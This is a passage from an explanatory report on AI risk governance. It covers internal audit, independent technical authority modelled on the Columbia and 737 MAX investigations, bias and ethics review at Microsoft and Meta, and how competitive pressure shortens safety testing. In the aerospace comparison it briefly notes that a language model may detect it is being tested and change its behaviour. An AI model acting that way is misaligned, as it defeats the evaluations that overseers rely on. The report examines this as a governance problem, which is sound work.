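- The second line consists of specialists, for example in risk management or law, who help the first line and challenge its decisions.
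- The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports directly to the board of directors.

Companies probably developed the three lines of defence scheme in the late 1990s or early 2000s, and regulators began to recommend it after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. It is now very common. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88 per cent said their organisations used it, including 96 per cent of those at financial institutions.

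The scheme is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units, but the study was small and measured only what managers believed. The scheme also failed to prevent several scandals, although the companies involved may have applied it badly.

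Its critics describe problems much like those in the reviewer calculation. Specialists in the second line may work so closely with profit-seeking colleagues that they adopt the same attitude to risk. They may also lack the skill to challenge the first line, or see only what it chooses to show them. In each case the lines tend to make the same mistakes, so a company with three may be little better protected than a company with one. People may also become less careful because they expect another line to catch the problem.

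#### Who would fill each line at a developer

At a research company such as OpenAI, Schuett would give the first line's duties to the senior researchers leading individual projects, and final responsibility to an executive such as the chief scientist. The second line would include the legal team and a central risk team under a chief risk officer. Schuett advises companies against giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams. These teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk, and may regard their job as research or advice.

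A safety department's title can be misleading, because a company may have hundreds of people studying risk and nobody whose job is to check that someone is responsible for each risk. But a central risk team with no background in AI could hardly challenge the people who train a model. Many of a developer's staff who could do this already work in safety research, so the developer would probably have to move some of them into the second line and make their new duties clear.

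Published safety frameworks do not always specify who fills these roles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they have an executive risk officer and a committee that advises management on risk. It gave G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, 25 per cent for the officer and 0 per cent for the committee. G42's framework describes a governance board, made up of its chief responsible AI officer, its general counsel and two other senior staff, that reviews safety protocols and oversees the company's most advanced models. G42 therefore has people who supervise risk, though its structure doesn't match the paper's categories. A low grade here reflects what a company has written down and may miss how its staff work in practice.

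#### Internal audit

In corporate governance, "internal audit" means a permanent team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board, though in everyday speech it can mean any check a company carries out on itself. The team judges how well the company manages risk. In Schuett's example, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust that assessment.

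The second report would make part-time directors less dependent on what executives tell them. An auditor with access to the company's meetings, staff and documents could tell the directors that a safety team had skipped an important test, or that managers had got a threshold raised after seeing the score.

Schuett proposes that such auditors at an AI developer examine how the company chooses its evaluations and challenge biased readings of the results. They would also check whether staff follow the safety framework in substance or only as a formality. This matters most when the framework calls for a pause, because a pause costs so much that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. The auditors could also hire outside experts to attack the company's systems and receive confidential reports from employees, such as an engineer whose manager has threatened to fire anyone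 who objects to a release.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish between audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. A model audit of Heron would check whether its capability tests measure what they are supposed to. A systems audit would check whether the logs record what Heron does and who can access its weights. A governance audit would examine the review gates and the rules for overriding them.

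Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, and their results go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. Governance audits are cheaper, and their findings last longer because a company's decision rules change less often than its models. They could also catch failures that capability tests would miss. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, for example, an auditor could have looked for the legal team's written exemption and asked who had confirmed it.

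Timing is a problem for both kinds of review. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. At that pace, an annual audit would cover about three releases, after the developer had already made its decisions. They suggest auditing different subjects at different intervals, so a developer might check its board's oversight once a year and its safeguards before every important launch. They also see advantages in an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, since internal staff can see the most sensitive information and outsiders add expertise and some independence.

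Schuett acknowledges that internal audit can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and an auditor who found flaws in that work might have delayed the model by further weeks or months. Senior managers can also gain informal influence over formally independent auditors, and few people know enough about both auditing and AI to do the job well. Schuett concludes that companies should still have internal audit, but should address these problems and use outside auditors as well.

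#### What developers have begun to do

When Schuett made the proposal in 2023, none of the leading AI developers appeared to have an internal audit team of this kind. OpenAI has since started to build one "from the ground up". Its undated job advertisement for a *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* lists model governance, responsible AI and human oversight of AI systems among the subjects the auditor will cover. The job involves reporting to the board as well as to executives and regulators. OpenAI has also advertised a companion post, *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, which covers finance, operations and compliance.

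The scope of the first job is wide enough to include reviewing a release, but the advertisement does not mention the *Preparedness Framework* or release decisions. The job requires long experience in fields such as cybersecurity or technology auditing, and knowledge of AI is only one of several requirements. OpenAI also wants its auditors to be both independent examiners and trusted advisers. These roles can conflict, since an auditor who helped design a review gate may later have to decide whether it works.

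Anthropic has an internal audit team too. One of its job advertisements concerns the computer systems used for the company's financial reporting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed American companies to control such systems. This kind of audit can prevent errors in the accounts, but it will not show directors whether a biology test was sound. To get the kind of audit Schuett proposed, either company would have to give its auditors explicit authority over safety decisions and staff who can understand those decisions.

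### Lessons from Columbia and the 737 MAX

Aerospace has tried both separate and embedded review, and investigators have examined its failures in detail. The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing at launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. They did not pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the wing in orbit.

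The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget and the technical requirements, so the same managers could trade one against another. The programme also funded the safety staff. The board therefore called for an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and approve or reject every waiver (permission to fly without meeting a requirement). NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also decide what counted as an abnormal event, so that programme managers could not redefine a warning as routine.

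In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, the problem was that reviewers worked for the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed selected employees of aircraft makers to check designs on its behalf, because they know the aircraft well and the agency has too few specialists to check everything itself. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, including on MCAS, a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down if a single sensor was faulty. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

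A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had failed to pass on important information. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of these employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also criticised FAA managers for siding with Boeing against the agency's own specialists in other cases. Those specialists were independent of Boeing because they worked outside the company, but their superiors could still overrule them.

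Both cases support having reviewers report to someone who is not responsible for the product schedule. They also suggest that who can grant exceptions matters as much as who sets the rule. At OpenAI, an executive accepts the residual risk, whereas the Columbia board's plan would have given a comparable decision, whether to grant an exception to a technical requirement, to people who were not responsible for launches.

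The comparison with Boeing is imperfect because the FAA delegated review tasks to Boeing's employees, while a reviewer at an AI developer normally applies the company's own framework on the company's behalf. The FAA had legal power over the aircraft and could take those tasks back. Boeing's reviewers had divided loyalties because they served both a regulator and an employer, but a developer's reviewers may have no outside authority to be loyal to.

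NASA and Boeing could also rely on more settled engineering knowledge. An independent authority can be responsible for a requirement that a wing panel survive a certain impact, because engineers can fire foam at a panel and measure the damage. No comparable test establishes that a language model will not deceive its users. A model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. The developer may also retrain it within a month of the test, while an aircraft maker must seek approval for important changes to a certified design.

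An AI developer that copied the Columbia board's proposal would therefore need its technical authority to write requirements before it could rule on waivers. Each requirement would have to be precise enough to show when a model violates it, such as a maximum rate at which a model may exceed its permissions in a specified set of tests. The authority would also need a way to update the requirements between models without letting a team that is about to miss one rewrite it.

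## Ethics and bias review in product companies

An ethics reviewer seldom has a requirement as precise as a maximum failure rate, so colleagues who accept every test result may still disagree with her. Much ethics review happens at companies that build AI into office software, social networks and other products, including some that also train models. Interviews with reviewers suggest that they can usually find and measure problems, but that other people decide whether to fix them.

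### The steps of a review

Suppose Larch, an imaginary maker of recruitment software, wants to use the language model Heron to rank job applicants. Larch's review has five steps. Technology workers have described these steps to researchers, though many companies skip some of them. Much of the detail comes from *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), which is based on interviews with 26 people with recent experience of AI ethics work at eight companies.

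The product manager, who plans the product and its schedule, first fills in an intake form that states what the tool does, whose data it uses and whether it could affect anyone's job, health or rights. A tool that corrects spelling might have to meet only a few standard requirements, but one that ranks applicants goes to a full review. If Larch's release process makes the ethics review compulsory, like the privacy and security reviews, the product cannot launch without it. If the review is optional, the manager can ignore the form without consequences for her, and the reviewers may first hear of the product when it launches. Some compulsory reviews began as optional. One of Ahlawat's participants remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part, before the company's leaders made the process mandatory.

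Next, the team writes an impact assessment, a longer document that sets out who could be harmed, how, and what would prevent it. Larch's would cover applicants with career gaps, applicants who write in a second language, and employers who trust the ranking too much. Larch could still drop the ranking at this point and use Heron only to summarise applications. Several practitioners told Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*) about cases where the solution was to leave AI out of a feature.

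A team that dislikes the review can give vague answers instead of refusing, and the reviewers then have to send the document back. At the more mature companies in Ahlawat's study, senior leaders read these documents closely and questioned results that looked cherry-picked. At other companies, reviewers struggled to get even a basic description of a model, sometimes because the people who built it had left.

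#### Testing for bias

For the bias test, Larch's reviewers run applications from two groups of 100 people through the tool. Experienced recruiters consider 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second to be qualified. In both groups, the tool shortlists 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the others. Its error rates for qualified and unqualified applicants are therefore the same in both groups, but it shortlists 45 people from the first group (40 + 5) and only 31 from the second (24 + 7).

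The product manager can call the tool fair because its error rates are equal across groups, while a reviewer can call it unfair because people in the first group are 45 per cent more likely to get an interview. The reviewer may also suspect that the recruiters' own idea of "qualified" is biased. Larch cannot decide which measure to use by doing more testing.

Many companies also lack data on their users' ethnicity or other characteristics. Some of Ahlawat's participants divided users by language, region or postcode instead. One team stopped dividing users into groups and tried to reduce differences between individual users' experiences, hoping this would also reduce differences between groups.

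If a product team refuses to cooperate with a test, reviewers may have to examine the product from outside. One participant had to write scripts to collect a product's outputs because the product teams had not provided access that matched what customers would use. At other companies, engineers automatically see fairness measures whenever they test a change, so no team has to agree to a separate test, although engineers can still ignore the results.

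#### Fixes and sign-off

Measuring a problem takes the product team little work, but fixing it can delay a launch or remove a feature, so most of the conflict arises at this stage. Larch's reviewers might ask the team to hide names and addresses from Heron and to let rejected applicants request a decision by a person. The team might hide the names now and promise the rest for a later version. Ahlawat and colleagues found that reviewers often accepted such a schedule and insisted only on essential changes before release.

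Product teams also tend to prefer quick fixes. One company added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems. In another case, an ethics team wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests. The product team considered the ability to answer them an important selling point and kept it, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere. When a team rejects a fix, reviewers can appeal to a sympathetic executive or to the company's lawyers. One participant said a single lawyer can override any executive's objection by calling a change a legal requirement.

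Finally, someone signs off on the release, perhaps with conditions. If Larch's head of responsible AI has to sign, a team that rejects her conditions cannot launch unless someone more senior overrules her. If she only advises, the team can launch without meeting them. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures was called in three months before a major launch, and recalled the company's message as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

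### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft has run a special review for high-impact uses of AI since 2019. Under the current rules, described in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a product needs this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, as a system that decides who gets healthcare first would
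- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might
- restrict human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds could restrict the right to assemble

Larch's tool would meet the first condition. The rule covers foreseeable misuse, so a team cannot avoid the review by describing only the use it intends.

Microsoft has automated part of the intake for generative AI products. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software then directs them to the requirements for their product. Microsoft says this helps non-experts understand their product's risks, and it has added quality checks on the results. The checks are important because a wrong answer could subject a risky product to less demanding requirements than it needs.

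Microsoft refers sensitive uses to its Office of Responsible AI, which works with the engineers or with the staff who build systems for particular customers. The office received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly a quarter of its cases since 2019. Over 30 per cent involved AI agents or similar autonomous tools, and nearly 30 per cent were systems built for a single customer, most often in healthcare. In the same year, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features.

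These numbers measure the reviewers' workload. To judge their influence, outsiders would need to know how many cases ended in refusal, redesign or approval without changes. Microsoft has said that reviews can end in refusal. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, the company reported in 2023 that it had declined to build and deploy some applications. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI also defines and updates a list of "restricted uses", so a product team can learn some limits before it starts work.

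Microsoft has also tried to involve reviewers earlier. In 2025 it started a programme that gives teams guidance on new abilities, such as an assistant's memory of past conversations, before the company has a formal policy on them. A memory feature has since gone through the sensitive-uses review, according to a Microsoft case study. The company also adopted a policy on emotional and social interactions with AI, which requires teams to limit humanlike behaviour and gives young users extra protection.

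Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the Responsible AI Council, which sits above the reviewers. The council includes corporate vice-presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business, and holds oversight meetings every quarter. It gives ethics staff a route to the most senior executives, but some of the people who oversee the rules also run businesses that have to follow them.

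### Who has the power

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and conferences. Most interviewees described their colleagues as friendly and willing to help, but product managers controlled the time and money for fairness work and resisted recommendations that would delay a launch. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model. A director at one large company told researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team.

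Ethics staff had no formal authority and relied on personal relationships, which reorganisations kept breaking. One intern had three managers in three months. Objecting could also damage a career. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to act as a whistle-blower one day, without protection. Participants thought that colleagues from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure, partly because their experience of discrimination made it harder to keep quiet.

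#### Shrinking the aims

Ahlawat and colleagues use the phrase "minimum viable ethics" for what remains after ethics staff adapt to their position. It plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version that a company can release. Ethics staff learned to present a concern as a legal risk, a product fault or a way out of a public scandal. One of Ali's interviewees rarely used the words "fairness" and "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

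This approach often works, since a speech recogniser that fails for people with a certain accent is unfair and also works badly. It works less well when few users are affected, or when the fairer product would be less profitable. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was "virtually no way" to start such work if it would clearly harm the product's results and the company faced no legal risk in the next few years. Another participant, whose team had moved from explaining AI decisions to legal compliance, felt that the team now served the company more than the people who used its products.

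The quality argument can make a product worse for the people it is meant to protect. If a company blocks words for certain identities to avoid offensive outputs, members of those groups may find that the product will not talk about them at all.

#### How product managers see it

Ethics staff tend to regard product managers as the people who decide, but product managers do not always see themselves that way. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs. The product managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders, and thought the important ethical decisions belonged to those leaders or to specialist teams. One assumed that colleagues had already approved a tool because so many teams had to deal with it before it reached the market.

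If both groups describe their companies accurately, an ethical problem can reach customers without anyone deciding to accept it. The ethics reviewer waits for the product manager to act, while the product manager assumes silence from the specialists means approval. At Larch, a rule that the product manager must record her reason for rejecting a recommendation would at least prevent this misunderstanding.

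In the survey, 77 per cent said that they or their team were unclear about what responsible use of generative AI involves. Some 47 per cent had taken steps to protect private data, which a manager can often do alone, but only 30 per cent had tested for bias. People whose employers had a policy on generative AI were much more likely to have done red teaming. Smith and colleagues estimate that their odds of having done so were about fourteen times as high, though a ratio of odds exaggerates the difference in probability. The estimate is also imprecise, because only about 43 people in the survey had done red teaming. Companies that already cared about testing may also have been more likely to write a policy.

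#### Review boards with the power to refuse

Reviewers have more authority in some industries outside technology. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports interviews with 17 technical staff from companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them worked with a board that reviewed algorithms, and five of those boards could stop a system's development or use. All five were in health or finance, while the only board at a technology company had no power to decide.

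The two finance boards required consensus, and their members reviewed models as part of their jobs. They could approve a low-risk model almost immediately, while a complex one took between two weeks and a month. At one health organisation, approval could take more than a year. A software company that updates its product every few weeks could not wait that long, but the finance boards show that binding review can be quick for some products.

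Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective ways to govern AI inside an organisation. Their evidence is mainly the opinions of the people they interviewed, almost none of whom could say how to measure a board's success. Some counted reviews and approvals. One person in finance pointed to the absence of public failures, but a company with a weak board could also avoid them by luck.

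#### Knowledge across jobs and regions

Reviewers also need colleagues who can recognise a problem. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, most of whom had experience developing AI. Managers and the analysts who define a product's requirements generally knew more about ethical principles than software testers did. Security and privacy specialists knew a lot about data protection but less about most other principles. This gap could be a serious weakness because many companies add ethics questions to an existing privacy review, but the survey included only 19 of these specialists.

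Participants from Europe reported less familiarity with most principles than North Americans did, except for data protection and the EU's AI Act. The difference may reflect modesty as much as knowledge, because people rated themselves. Someone who is familiar with a principle also may not be able to apply it to a product or persuade a manager to delay a launch.

### Rejecting an idea before anyone builds it

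Ethical objections may have more effect when a company is still choosing what to build. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Making the Right Thing* with 15 professionals in four teams, who pretended to work for the same educational technology company. In a 90-minute workshop, each person rated six ideas for AI products on their value to users, technical difficulty, cost and possible harm. The teams then discussed the ratings and placed each idea on a chart of risk against benefit. The researchers had not mentioned ethics when they recruited the participants.

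All four teams judged the same two ideas to be high-risk and of little benefit. One was a system to evaluate teachers, and the other would monitor students' faces and eye movements during exams for signs of cheating. The teams expected school administrators to value and pay for the teacher evaluation system, but decided that the danger to teachers outweighed this benefit. They also doubted that either system would work well. A nervous student can look like a cheat, and nervousness looks different in different cultures.

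Ethics was therefore only one of several reasons to reject these ideas, and the study cannot show whether it would have been enough on its own. A real team would also find it harder to drop an idea, since nobody in the workshop had promised the exam monitor to a customer or spent a year on it. Still, the result supports the complaint that companies consult ethics staff too late. An idea that exists only on a card is easy to drop, and the participants seemed willing to do so.

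### How far to trust the interviews

Interviews are a good way to find out how a recommendation fails. A company's published policy would not show that a product team kept its launch date secret, or that a reviewer had to collect data from her own employer's website. When separate groups of researchers hear the same story from people at different companies, one bad workplace is unlikely to explain it.

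These studies are much less useful for finding out how often this happens. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, and many of those who declined mentioned confidentiality agreements or other legal worries. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, although those with the worst experiences may be the most afraid to. Smith and colleagues recruited some of their product managers through a large technology company, which promised not to look at the data. Google funded the study. People who volunteer for research on responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

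Ethics staff often see only part of the decision. Many of Ahlawat's participants admitted that they knew little about how product teams weighed their advice. None of these studies followed recommendations through to release and measured whether the products treated people better. A company could use its own records to compare complaints and error rates between products whose teams accepted a recommendation and products whose teams refused one. Teams probably refuse the most difficult changes, so the company would have to allow for that in the comparison.

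The older findings only partly hold up. In a June 2026 study, Smith and colleagues still describe unclear responsibilities and rewards for launching products quickly, but they disagree with the earlier work about how much freedom product managers have. The finding that reviewers join late may be out of date at the largest companies. Only a small minority in Ali's study described compulsory impact assessments at the start of a project, whereas Microsoft now applies formal reviews to thousands of products a year. No study has tested whether these newer processes give reviewers more power to refuse.

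### Automated review at Meta

Meta has gone further than Microsoft in automating review. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* described internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of Meta's product risk assessments, nearly all of which people had done until then. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and an AI system would assess the risk, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* reports that teams would usually get an instant decision, and a person would look at the case only in some high-risk situations. Products in the European Union would keep a separate process.

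Meta told Fortune (2025) that it used technology for "low-risk decisions" and relied on people for new or complex issues, but it neither confirmed nor denied the details. The documents that NPR saw suggested a wider use of automation, as Meta was also considering it for AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the coverage was a mischaracterisation and that "AI is not making risk decisions" at Meta.

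In TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*, a former employee called Meta's plan to automate risk assessments almost self-defeating, because close scrutiny of new products regularly found problems that the company should have taken more seriously. EPIC, an American privacy campaign group, argued that a reviewer has to understand who will use a product and whom it will affect, which a technical description does not reveal. EMARKETER relayed a report that Meta's privacy teams might lose the authority to delay launches. That would be a bigger change than the automation, because even a perfect assessment would achieve little if nobody could act on it.

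#### The system in 2026

In March 2026, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products wrote that the company had turned its privacy review into a broader "Risk Review" built around AI (Protti, 2026, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*). The AI fills in forms, finds the applicable legal requirements and looks for problems in code while engineers are still writing it. In most cases it does a "first pass", after which experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the most difficult cases. Meta carries out tens of thousands of these reviews a year.

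A system that examines every product from the first lines of code could solve the problem of late consultation, and nobody would have to persuade a busy manager to hold a meeting. It can also apply the same rule to every product. Protti's description is closer to Sherman's assurance than to a fully automatic process. But even if people formally make the decisions, a first pass strongly influences the outcome because it determines which products they examine closely.

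Suppose a company reviews 20,000 products a year, and 200 of them have a serious problem. If the AI flags 80 per cent of these, it sends 160 to the experts and classes the other 40 as low-risk. If the experts then check a random 5 per cent of the low-risk cases, they will find about two of the 40. They could find more by choosing cases in which the AI had low confidence, or products for children.

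Human reviewers miss problems too, so Meta could make a strong case for its system by publishing error rates for both the system and the reviewers. Protti says the results "are clear" but gives no such figures. Letting AI both fill in the form and assess it is also dangerous, since the assessment may miss a risk that the description leaves out. Microsoft's researchers have found that using one AI system to judge another can produce unreliable conclusions about safety.

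### What replaced the closed teams

Several companies have closed teams that worked on ethics or long-term risks. In early 2023, Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's principles. It kept the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules, and now relies on "champions" inside product groups for much of the daily work. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of its members to generative AI. Protti's compliance organisation is now responsible for Meta's product reviews.

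OpenAI dissolved two teams in 2024, one that worked on controlling future AI systems and one that studied how ready the world was for them. Neither team's main job was to check products for bias, so these closures are weak evidence about ethics review.

Microsoft and Meta kept formal review but lost specialist teams. Formal review may be enough for problems that a rule already covers, but new problems are harder to handle because a product group's champion has another job and a compliance officer looks first for a legal requirement. In some companies the replacement was weaker still, and one of Ahlawat's participants continued part of a dismissed ethics employee's work as a volunteer.

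### Why bias rarely stops a release

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, but comparable cases of a developer withholding a major model because of bias are hard to find. One reason is that few developers have set a threshold for bias. When one of Ali's interviewees gave engineers a fairness tool, they asked him whether they had to reach 80 or 85 per cent, and he often had no clear answer. Without a threshold, a reviewer has to make a new case for each delay to a team that already has a release date.

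The two kinds of harm also look different to an executive. A cyberattack can cause sudden, irreversible damage, and people would blame the company for it. A biased ranking tool slightly lowers many applicants' chances, and most of them never find out. The company can tell itself that human recruiters are biased too and that it will improve the next version. That argument is reasonable for a small trial but much weaker for a tool that thousands of employers use, because an applicant whom one recruiter rejects unfairly can try another, while the same tool may reject her at every employer that uses it.

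Fixing bias can also be more disruptive. A developer can often deal with a dangerous ability by blocking a small number of requests, and most customers will never notice. If Larch corrects its ranking, every employer may get a different list of candidates, and some will complain that the tool has become worse.

However, ethics review has more influence than cancelled releases show. A company that drops an idea early, as the teams in the workshop did, has no release to cancel and no reason to announce the decision. Lawyers can also force changes where the law prohibits discrimination. Bias findings may therefore change more products than is publicly known, though nobody has counted these changes.

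A product company can set a limit on bias more easily than a model developer can. People use Heron for everything from translation to medical notes, and no single limit could cover all those uses, whereas Larch's tool has one purpose. Before testing, Larch could decide that the tool's rejection rate for qualified applicants may not differ by more than two percentage points between groups. If the tool normally rejects about 20 per cent of qualified applicants, Larch would need roughly 6,500 qualified people from each group to detect a two-point gap reliably, and it may never have that many from a small minority. Its reviewers could then submit the same applications under different names, which requires fewer cases because only the name changes. This test would miss bias that enters through schools, addresses or career gaps.

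## How commercial pressure reaches the review

When executives announce a release date or a rival releases a similar product, reviewers have less time, looser rules or more to lose by objecting. Executives therefore rarely need to tell a reviewer to approve something unsafe. Larch, for example, can set a limit on bias before it tests its recruitment tool, and still drop the limit when the tool fails a week before launch.

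### Launch dates that shorten testing

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that company leaders had set the date in advance and that safety staff had felt pressure to hurry. Before the tests began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that the evaluations of catastrophic risk took one week, which was enough time to complete them, but that the schedule had been tight and the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

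Outside red teamers tested successive versions of GPT-4o for months, but OpenAI rushed the tests that its own safety framework required. The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had nine days for them and no time to double-check their work, and that an analysis after the May launch put the model above an internal standard for persuasion. The system card, which OpenAI published in August, nearly three months after the launch, rated persuasion "medium". The framework of the time allowed release at that level, so longer testing might not have changed the decision, but OpenAI made it before staff had time to check the results.

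In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run tests that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week with its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

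Automation speeds up a fixed set of tests, but it helps less with problems that testers find by exploring. Suppose a tester has a 2 per cent chance each day of discovering a dangerous ability in Heron. She has a 13 per cent chance of finding it in a week and a 97 per cent chance in six months. If ten testers work independently for a week, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one of them finds it. A developer can therefore make up for some of the lost time with more people, but only if they do not all try the same things.

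In 2025, developers also released some models before publishing safety documents, or without publishing them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published a model card some weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Deployers who adopted these models at launch did so without the developer's usual account of their risks.

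The system card for GPT-6 Astra was ready on time in 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute did not have long enough to finish its tests. A developer could protect testing time by counting it from the day reviewers receive the final version. If the engineers deliver that version two weeks late, the launch then moves back two weeks and the reviewers keep their full testing time.

### The private incentive to release

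A developer can read its test results honestly and still release a model that it should hold back. Suppose Heron has a 2.4 per cent chance of being unsafe, the figure calculated earlier for a model that a single reviewer has passed. Releasing it is worth 1 if it is safe and does harm of 100 if it is not. The expected benefit to society is 0.98 and the expected harm is 2.4, so the developer should wait. But the developer may bear much less than the full harm, because victims cannot trace the damage to Heron or because a bankrupt company cannot pay for all of it. If it bears a fifth, it expects to gain 0.98 and lose 0.48, so it releases the model.

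With these numbers, society should accept a release only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below about 1 per cent, while the developer accepts anything below about 4.8 per cent. Better testing does not remove the disagreement over models whose chance of being unsafe falls between the two figures.

The calculation assumes that the developer keeps the whole benefit. If customers get half of it, the developer's expected gain falls to 0.49, barely more than its expected loss. A developer that got a fifth of the benefit and bore a fifth of the harm would make the same choice as society would.

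A rival can make it harder to justify delaying a release. Suppose one more month of testing and repairs would cut the chance of an unsafe release to 0.4 per cent, and the delay would normally reduce the benefit by a tenth. If a competitor is about to launch, the delay would reduce the benefit by half instead.

| Choice | Developer's expected result | Society's expected result from this model |
|---|---|---|
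| Release now | +0.50 | −1.42 |
| Test for another month, no rival close behind | +0.82 | +0.50 |
| Test for another month, rival takes half the benefit | +0.42 | +0.10 |

Without the rival, the developer tests, because its own share of the harm is enough to justify testing. With the rival, it does better by releasing immediately, although the extra month would still be better for society. The table leaves out the harm that the rival's own model might do.

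### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

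Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way gives the follower a payoff of almost *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore does better by undercutting when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1.

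In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, a team that wins with a lead of 0.3 under complete enmity has a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.6, which reduces the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. They also found that more teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks the more they know about one another's capabilities.

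In the race model, teams cut their precautions even though each would suffer the disaster in full, because losing is also bad for them. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would correct the private incentive in the Heron example, but it would not end this kind of race. A bigger lead or less hostility between competitors would help. Leads seem to be small, since Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

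Real competition is less extreme. Developers release many models, several companies can make money at once, and some safety work improves a product instead of slowing it down. But people inside the companies describe the same pressure. In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

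### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI promises to confirm rigorously that the risks in the world have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

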